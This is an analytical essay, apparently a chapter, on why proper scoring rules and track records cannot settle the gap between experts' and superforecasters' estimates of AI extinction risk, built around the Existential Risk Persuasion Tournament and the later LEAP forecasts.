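### The sample size for a disagreement as large as the XPT's

Suppose one forecaster says *p* and is right, and a rival says *q*. On each question, the forecaster who is right can expect to beat the rival's log score by

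gain = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is the expected log-likelihood gain per question, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Log scores add up over independent questions, and the difference between two totals is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The number of questions it takes, on average, to reach a likelihood ratio of *R* is therefore about

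*N* = ln(*R*) / gain

A ratio of 20 to 1 is a reasonable target. It would move an observer from 50% to 95%. If the organisers stopped as soon as the ratio reached 20 to 1 in either direction, they would have at most a one-in-20 chance of stopping in favour of the wrong forecast. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

Suppose the experts say 3% and the superforecasters say 0.38% on each of many independent questions. If the superforecasters are right, they gain 0.0267 on each event that doesn't happen and lose 2.07 on each one that does. Their expected gain is 0.0187 per question, so it takes 3.0/0.0187, or about 160 questions, to reach 20 to 1. If the experts are right, their expected gain is 0.0361 per question, so it takes only about 83. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of forecasts.

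| Forecasts compared | Questions needed if the lower is right | Questions needed if the higher is right |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 2.13% (XPT medians for AI catastrophe) | 45 | 26 |
| 3% and 0.38% (XPT medians for AI extinction) | 160 | 83 |
| 1% and one in a million | 300 | 37 |
| One in 10,000 and one in a million | 32,000 | 8,300 |

When two forecasts are very far apart and the lower one is right, the number of resolved questions needed to tell them apart is about three divided by the higher forecast. So it takes about 300 questions to discredit a mistaken forecast of 1%, and about 30,000 to discredit one of 0.01%. These numbers hardly depend on how far the true risk is below the forecast.

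The third row is Narayanan and Kapoor's example of two people who disagree about AI. They argue that no scoring rule adequately penalizes someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, but 300 independent questions of this kind would be enough to detect the mistake with the log score.

These are averages, and individual results would vary a lot. If the superforecasters were right, 160 questions would have a 54% chance of producing no events, which would favour them by 71 to 1. They would have a 33% chance of producing exactly one event, which would cut the ratio to 9 to 1, and a 12% chance of producing two or more, which would leave the two groups even or favour the other group. The organisers would need about 350 questions to have a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1, whichever group was right.

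The formula also assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. If the true rate were about 1.3%, neither group would gain on the other on average, and more questions wouldn't help. Serafini and colleagues use a stricter test, which supports one forecast only if the data rule out, with 95% confidence, every true rate at which the other would score better. They apply it to forecasts of one in 1,000 and one in 3,000 over 10,000 independent cases. Under the Brier rule, the test is inconclusive 79% of the time if the higher forecast is right and 85% of the time if the lower one is. By the formula above, 7,000 to 10,000 cases would be enough to produce a ratio of 20 to 1 on average. An organiser who doubted that either group had the right number would want the stricter test, which requires more questions.

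### Why more questions about AI don't add up to 160

If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, for example, that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.027. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 113 such results in a row, each from an independent century.

An organiser might try to reach the required number by adding other questions about harm from AI, but those harms would share causes. Suppose 160 harms can happen only if somebody builds a superintelligent AI this century. An expert puts the chance of that at 30% and a superforecaster puts it at 3.8%. They agree that if the AI is built, each harm has a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others. The expert's forecast on each question is therefore 3%, and the superforecaster's is 0.38%.

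If nobody builds such an AI, none of the harms happens. Anyone who treated the 160 questions as independent would conclude that the evidence favoured the superforecaster by 71 to 1. The correct ratio is 96.2% to 70%, or about 1.4 to 1, because the answers settle only one disagreement between the two forecasters, which is whether anyone builds the AI. If somebody does build it, about 16 of the harms happen. Treating the questions as independent would then give a ratio of about five trillion to one in the expert's favour, when the correct ratio is 30% to 3.8%, or about 8 to 1.

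Any two questions in this example have a correlation of only about 0.1 or less, but even a correlation that small does a lot of damage when there are many questions. The political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, work out the effect for elections. If a forecaster predicts *N* states in each of *T* elections, and the correlation between results within an election is *ρ*, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

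*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/(*N* × *T*) + *σ*²*ρ*/*T*

where *σ*² is the variance for a single state. More states shrink the first term, but only more elections shrink the second. It follows that *N* states in one election are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 50 states and the District of Columbia are worth between eight and nine.

Grimmer and colleagues also simulated future elections in which one forecaster had the correct model and political conditions never changed. Using state-level Brier scores, it took 21 elections, or 84 years, to reliably tell that forecaster's predictions apart from *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast.

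Election forecasters get a new election every four years, but for questions about how AI turns out this century, *T* stays at one. If the correlation between questions is 0.1, 160 AI questions would give as much information as nine or ten independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that above ten. Matching 160 independent questions would require a correlation below about 0.006, even with an unlimited supply of AI questions.

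Gambling can also raise a forecaster's ranking when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes someone in 2023 answering a long list of questions about US politics in 2025, who thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. The best way to finish first is to pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. Half the time this gives excellent scores across the whole list, which a careful forecaster who allows for both results can't match. Similarly, someone who guessed right about a single turning point in AI could look like a skilled forecaster.

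Questions about pandemics and nuclear war would have outcomes that depend less on AI. They may also be relevant to AI risk, since the Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. If general pessimism explains all three, a forecaster's record on pandemics would provide some evidence about that pessimism. But those catastrophes are rare too, and a forecaster who is accurate about pandemics may not be accurate about AI.

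### Cutting the century into years

Asking every year whether AI will cause extinction in the next twelve months would give 78 questions between 2023 and 2100, but together they would provide no more evidence than the single question. If the risk is the same every year, the experts' 3% becomes 0.039% a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.0049%. Each year of survival then favours the superforecasters by a ratio of 1.00034. Multiplying the 78 yearly ratios gives 1.027, exactly the ratio from the single question.

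This holds even if forecasters spread the risk unevenly across years. A forecaster's chance of survival to 2100 is the product of their yearly chances of survival, so the yearly ratios always multiply to 99.62% over 97%. If the experts put their whole 3% in the 2030s and the superforecasters spread theirs evenly, the cumulative ratio would reach 1.030 by the end of 2040, then fall to 1.027 by 2100. Yearly questions can provide evidence sooner when people disagree about timing, but they don't increase the total evidence from surviving to 2100.

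The log score reflects this, because the yearly scores add up to the score on the whole question. MacKay notes that it is the only score that is consistent with conditional probability in this way. Under the Brier rule, splitting the question into years reduces the total gap between the two groups' scores from 0.0009 to about 0.00001, even though the forecasts and the outcome are the same.

In their earthquake work, Serafini and colleagues increase the number of cases by adding new ones with the same probability, as if they had applied the forecast to a larger region or a longer period, rather than by splitting existing ones. Forecasters of AI extinction have only one world to apply their forecasts to. According to Tetlock and colleagues, critics who think forecasts of such risks can't be improved argue that it may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated, and that even then the results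 will come from a single run of history.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that no track record can currently show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better forecast of AI extinction, but the reason they draw from their calculation is wrong. Proper scoring rules can show which of two forecasts this far apart is better if there are a few hundred independent cases to score, but AI extinction is a single case.

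## Why the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cannot resolve its AI-risk questions

The XPT's organisers couldn't wait for a few hundred independent cases to score forecasts against, so they hoped argument could partly substitute for scores. If experts and superforecasters spent four months explaining their forecasts to one another, with prizes for good explanations, the two groups' forecasts might at least move closer together.

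The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers. Her version must be a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate, plus 15 people who studied long-run risks in general.

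Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from every field, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own one last time. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and wrote more than five million words.

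Every participant had to answer the existential-risk questions and a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as those on the cost of training the largest AI models. There were 172 questions in all, apparently counting each date separately, and the main dates were 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100. In the AI questions, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier surveys had used "AI risk" for anything from a nuisance to the end of humanity.

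### What the prizes rewarded

The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, which they would calculate with a proper scoring rule once the short-run questions had resolved. They also paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful.

For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants gave their own forecast and guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast, but only the two guesses affected their score. The medians of 3% and 0.38% come from participants' own forecasts, which Karger calls "unincentivised". The 2050 and 2100 questions therefore rewarded accuracy about other people's opinions, although Hadshar lists incentives for accuracy among the features that distinguish the XPT from ordinary expert surveys.

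### The AI forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast. The experts here are the AI specialists only.

| Question | Group | Number of forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
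| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Medians conceal a wide range of opinion. One participant later wrote that they had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about extinction mostly because they disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast for 2100 by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to cause extinction. The results are fairly close, at 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. In the teams' written arguments, people who thought extinction unlikely said that it would be hard to kill the millions who live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet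 invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

### Three dates, and no useful score at any of them

The tournament took place 78 years before 2100, when a participant who was then 30 would be 108. At the time of the tournament, a $1,000 prize payable in 2100 was worth about $213 to someone who discounted the future at 2% a year, and $22 at 5%, even if they were sure to live long enough to collect it. If the extinction question resolved "yes", almost nobody would be left to pay the prize or collect it.

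Many participants will live to see 2050, but both the superforecasters and the experts thought most of the extinction risk came after that. Going by the median forecasts, about 92% of the superforecasters' estimated risk and 63% of the experts' falls in the second half of the century.

The organisers planned to score these questions against events only for 2030. The next table shows how little we would learn from a "no" at each date. It lists the likelihood ratios in favour of the superforecasters' medians and the number of independent "no" results needed to reach 20 to 1.

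| Date | Ratio if no AI catastrophe | Results needed | Ratio if no AI extinction | Results needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.003 | 880 | 1.0002 | about 15,000 |
| 2050 | 1.045 | 69 | 1.011 | 279 |
| 2100 | 1.11 | 29 | 1.027 | 113 |

If humanity survived to 2030, an observer who had thought the two groups equally credible would then put a 50.005% probability on the superforecasters' extinction forecast being the right one. The two forecasts are so close that cash prizes would also give forecasters little reason to report one rather than the other. Suppose a tournament paid $1,000 for a perfect Brier score on this question, nothing for the worst possible score, and proportionate amounts in between. A forecaster who gave one group's probability when the other's was right would lose an expected 0.004 cents.

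An AI catastrophe by 2030 would be much more informative. It would favour the experts by 35 to 1, enough to raise the same observer's confidence in them from 50% to 97%, and most people would survive to see the result. But even the experts gave it only a 1 in 286 chance. Survivors might also disagree about the cause. Karger points out that progress in AI could increase the danger from pathogens and nuclear weapons, and any definition of a death caused by AI would be hard to apply to a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus.

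The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks, but none of the AI questions in the table.

### Four months of argument

In their private first-stage forecasts, the AI experts' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Both groups had lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters had moved further from the experts' initial median.

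Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this much convergence. The convergence is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and people who have argued in teams for months don't make independent forecasts. News during those months may also have reassured the experts that AI safety was getting more attention. Karger concludes that persuasion was "largely a wash" overall. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

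Whether this is surprising depends on what the two groups were arguing about. Evidence that both groups weigh equally can't close the gap between them, because under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, it multiplies both groups' odds by the same likelihood ratio. If both agreed that a new argument doubled the odds of extinction, the experts would go from 3% to 5.8% and the superforecasters from 0.38% to 0.76%, leaving them almost as far apart in relative terms. To reach 3%, the superforecasters would have had to accept evidence that raised their odds about eightfold and that the experts had already taken into account.

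The experts' opinion might have been evidence of that kind, since it is some reason to worry if well-informed people are worried. But Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, recalls experts who based their forecasts on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Superforecasters replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and such exchanges made no progress.

### Did distance from the answer harden opinions?

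In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) later offered a psychological explanation for the stalemate. They argue that it would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Someone who forecasts next month's election may soon look foolish, and so has a reason to take the other side's arguments seriously. That reason is weaker when the answer is further away.

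Two findings support this account. The participants most convinced that AI is dangerous made particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding is also what we would expect if honest forecasters held different theories. Suppose one thinks that some measure of AI progress will double every two years until 2050, while another thinks the doubling will stop in 2034. Starting from 2022, both predict a sixteenfold increase by 2030. By 2050, the first predicts an increase of about 16,000 times and the second an increase of 64 times. This gap comes from their theories, not from carelessness about the distant future. Karger similarly says in the interview that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning.

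The second finding may also have an innocent explanation. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members often regard AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People whose friends are worried about AI may overestimate how worried everyone else is.

The medians don't help us choose between these explanations. Between the 2030 and 2100 extinction questions, the gap between the medians grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points but shrinks as a ratio, from 200 to 8. The 2030 question also doesn't show how people forecast when they expect their errors to be exposed, because almost no forecaster would be embarrassed if humanity survived to 2030.

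A better test would ask two randomly chosen groups the same question and tell only one of them to expect feedback. The XPT didn't allow this comparison, because its distant questions were also the ones that the organisers didn't score against events. The explanation remains plausible but unproven. A sceptic who says 0.0001% is as safe from embarrassment in the near future as an expert who says 3%, so the theory might explain why neither changed their estimate, but it gives no reason to prefer either one.

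### Different views of how fragile the world is

A rival explanation is that the two groups came to the tournament with different worldviews. People who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics too, and Karger suspects that an underlying belief about whether the world is resilient or fragile explains this pattern.

General pessimism can't explain the experts' higher estimates, because both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. For nuclear war, which has no comparable record, the specialists said about 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%. The experts were more pessimistic about risks that depended on human behaviour and for which there was little data.

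The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar dates for the arrival of advanced AI, 2046 and 2060 respectively. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% or 3%. Many superforecasters seem to have expected society to absorb very capable machines gradually.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered this survey raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The assumption only reduced the gap between the groups from ninefold to sixfold. It should have removed most of the gap if they had disagreed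 mainly about whether such AI was coming. The comparison is rough because the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament did.

Karger concedes that the tournament can't show whether forecasts reflect a general temperament or a reasoned belief that the risks are connected. Someone who expects AI to make engineered pandemics and nuclear war more likely should give high estimates for all three. Both explanations could be true. A person's worldview may determine their first forecast, and a preference for confirming evidence may then keep them from revising it.

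### Low effort and early departures

Some participants thought the explanation was simply that many people hadn't tried very hard. The organisers had apparently counted one of these participants as a superforecaster, but this participant denied being one and reported that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. A teammate had argued that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw forecasters give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A biology specialist admitted going along with everyone else on the AI questions, though the medians for AI experts wouldn't include those answers.

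Participants on both sides complained about the other side's expertise. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found that many colleagues dismissed recent progress as more hype and didn't look at it closely enough to see why he disagreed. A more sceptical participant thought that most of the worried camp had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. McCluskey also felt that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and that the nearly three months of discussion had yielded little after the first couple of weeks. Others blamed the format, including one who had never known a written comment thread to change anyone's mind and wanted to set up calls instead.

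Many participants dropped out before the two groups had finished debating. Of the 169 who started, 111 completed all four stages (72 superforecasters and 39 experts). About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. The AI results include 88 superforecasters, so the final medians must include forecasts from people who had left and could no longer update them. Karger accepts that this may have hidden some changes of opinion, but thinks the dropouts would probably not have changed their minds much. Nobody can check this, because the dropouts missed the rest of the debate.

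Recruitment may also have distorted the results. More than 500 people applied, some after reading about the tournament on blogs or Twitter, and the organisers selected those with the most expertise. Karger calls the experts a "convenience sample". Those most alarmed about AI may have been too busy working on it to spend months on a tournament, and three superforecasters told Karger they had declined because they thought the experts were wrong. If such cases were common, the XPT understates the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The large number of effective altruists among the experts could have the opposite effect.

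Karger replies that critics can complain about participants' effort in any study, and that the XPT got more engagement from its participants than earlier surveys on the subject. Karger also says that the discussions ranged from excellent to something like "two 10-year-olds arguing". A later experiment answers the complaint better. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and Karger says that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand one another's arguments. The worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants may have been unusually stubborn, since the organisers chose them for their disagreement. But the result makes it hard to believe that a few more weeks of diligent discussion would have brought the XPT's two groups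 to agreement.

### What outside reviewers criticised

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released two assessments of the tournament in summer 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. It later had the AI model Claude compare the original report with the 2025 journal article. That comparison, *Deep Analysis*, lists the reviewers' main points and notes that the organisers gave no written response.

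One criticism was that the report's confidence intervals didn't properly capture uncertainty. The organisers calculated how much each group's median might vary if they had drawn a different sample of similar people. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes, the top of this range was only about twice the bottom. But if all 88 superforecasters had given the same wrong number, the interval would have had no width. The intervals don't measure how unsure each forecaster was or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

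The Unjournal also raised the possibility that the earlier forecasts shown to participants had influenced them. The background material for the AI questions listed seven previous estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. This may have moved the experts towards their estimate of 3%, but the superforecasters were given the same list and estimated 0.38%. The list could explain the gap only if it affected the experts much more.

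According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal article doesn't add the statistical tests that the reviewers wanted, but it acknowledges a possible design mistake. After the first stage, participants could often see who held which view, and people find it easier to change their minds in private. The article suggests keeping forecasts anonymous throughout any future tournament of this kind. For its next study, on nuclear risk, the institute dropped the four months of discussion and set out to survey about 100 experts instead. Karger reasoned that the first forecasts were the ones worth collecting, because the XPT's participants had hardly moved from theirs.

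## Whether accuracy on short-run questions identifies the better long-run forecaster

Nobody can yet score the XPT's forecasts for 2100, but it might be possible to find out which group forecast the first few years best and give its long-run estimates more weight. The organisers hoped to learn whether this would work. By mid-2025 they knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-run questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

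The Forecasting Research Institute reports how far each group's accuracy was from the typical participant's, in standard deviations of participants' accuracy. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally skilled groups of 80 people about one time in four.

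A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which corresponds to the 3rd percentile. The questions therefore separated the tournament's participants from the public sample, but not the superforecasters from the experts.

### Why assuming no change scored so well

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says the algorithms did well because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly and many others were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

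Unlikely events make a no-change forecast look more accurate than it is, because it treats them as impossible and they usually don't occur. Suppose a tournament asks about 20 independent disasters, each with a 2% chance of happening before the deadline. A perfect forecaster says 2% every time, while the no-change forecast is always zero. There is a 67% chance that no disaster happens and the no-change forecast wins, with a perfect Brier score of 0 against the perfect forecaster's 0.0004. If one disaster happens, the perfect forecaster wins with a score of 0.048 against 0.050.

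An algorithm that always predicts no change would also put the chance of human extinction at zero every year. It would have been right every year so far, but that doesn't show that extinction is impossible.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but not a mistake that most of them share, and most participants made the same mistake on AI.

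### Four surprises about AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Three questions asked about scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each outcome that occurred.

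| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. An observer who started with 50% confidence in the experts would then have 98.5% confidence in them.

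The questions aren't independent, because better language models raise all four results. In 2023, for example, the record scores on both MATH and MMLU came from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Suppose, at the other extreme, that any AI good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to produce the other three results. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of Olympiad gold alone, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The likelihood ratio would be 3.7 to 1, enough to move the observer from 50% to 79%. The right ratio is probably between this one and the one that assumes independence, but I doubt anyone could determine it from four questions.

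The experts' lead may also come partly from hearing news early. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters on MATH and MMLU, using newer Metaculus forecasts because the results were not yet in. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters had thought a MATH score above 55% very unlikely by 2024. Just before that stage closed, a Google model called Minerva had raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time. One XPT participant commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Such early knowledge is an advantage on short-run questions but is little help in forecasting what will happen by 2100.

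On climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Perhaps specialists expect more of new technology than generalists do, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

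### The record since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025, and *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Every month the institute asks AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters for forecasts about AI. It also surveys the public.

The panel has also mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared the panel's forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the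 end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Specialists have made very large mistakes too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Superforecasters had also thought this unlikely. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

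Some forecasters have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

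Forecasters who were mostly worried about AI did well on one year of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mainly early in their careers, whom the AI Digest recruited online. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a programming test (88% against 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Their biggest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

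Superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability. The experts expected this by 2030. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence would arrive this century, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In 2022, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but the group that underestimated AI progress most in the XPT no longer expects slower progress than the experts do.

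### Do accurate forecasters see more risk, or less?

The institute also divided XPT participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result rules out a strong link but could easily miss a moderate one. With 169 people, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.15 or below about -0.15. A score from 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose the same people's scores on another 38 questions would have a correlation of 0.5 with their first scores. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would then show up as about 0.14, and the test would more likely than not miss it.

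Even a correlation of 0.2 might matter here because people's estimates vary so much. If one standard deviation in those estimates is a factor of ten, the risks given by the most and least skilled quarters of participants would differ on average by a factor of about three.

Using only the AI questions would make the test more relevant but much weaker. On the same assumptions, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.09 with a score from four questions, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 900 participants. Adding more AI benchmarks might make scores steadier without measuring skill any better, since a person who expected fast progress would do well on all of them.

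Epoch AI's survey comes closer to an AI-only test. It compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the AI benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second averaged 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled. But the survey grouped people by when they expected such machines, not by how dangerous they thought the machines would be, and few of its forecasters were unworried.

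### Speed and danger

Some defenders of long-run forecasting think that short-run records should already affect whom we trust. They argue that if AI progress keeps surprising someone, we have less reason to believe their claim that AI is all hype. They also argue that if a crowd such as Metaculus's keeps getting AI right, it probably understands what drives progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because knowing who predicts AI progress best would help weight longer-run forecasts.

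On this view, superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress discredit their low estimates of extinction. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 may have assumed too readily that things would stay as they are, and the same habit would produce a low estimate of extinction. That low estimate may also have depended on AI remaining weak for decades.

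The sceptic can reply that the four results concerned how fast AI would improve, not whether it would kill anyone. Suppose an observer gives a 40% chance that AI will improve fast and be dangerous, 40% that it will improve slowly and be fairly safe, and 20% that it will improve fast and be fairly safe. Evidence that favours fast progress by 65 to 1 raises the chance of fast and dangerous AI to 66%. Further evidence about speed could never raise it above 67%, because fast progress would produce the same benchmark scores whether AI was dangerous or fairly safe.

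The speed of AI progress does bear indirectly on the risk of catastrophe, and LEAP gives some idea of how much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Someone who accepts those two figures, treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would have an overall estimate of 3.6%. If they raised the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their estimate would rise to 6.8%.

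That is a substantial increase, but in the XPT the experts' median for AI catastrophe was more than five times the superforecasters'. Fast progress therefore gives someone with a low estimate good reason to raise it, but not to adopt the experts' figure outright. The institute's follow-up survey to the XPT supports this, since assuming the arrival of very capable AI closed only part of the gap in extinction estimates.

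A few results bear more directly on danger. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that the models could give beginners meaningful help in creating such a threat. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of what its models could do, so it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. However, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which fits the view of many superforecasters that society will absorb capable AI gradually.

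The LEAP survey that asked about catastrophe also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave this a 70% chance and the experts gave it 62%. A forecaster who expects more disasters of that size doesn't have to give extinction a higher chance, because they may also expect early disasters to prompt governments to act. Some of the panel's forecasters made this argument.

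### From ordinary questions to the tail

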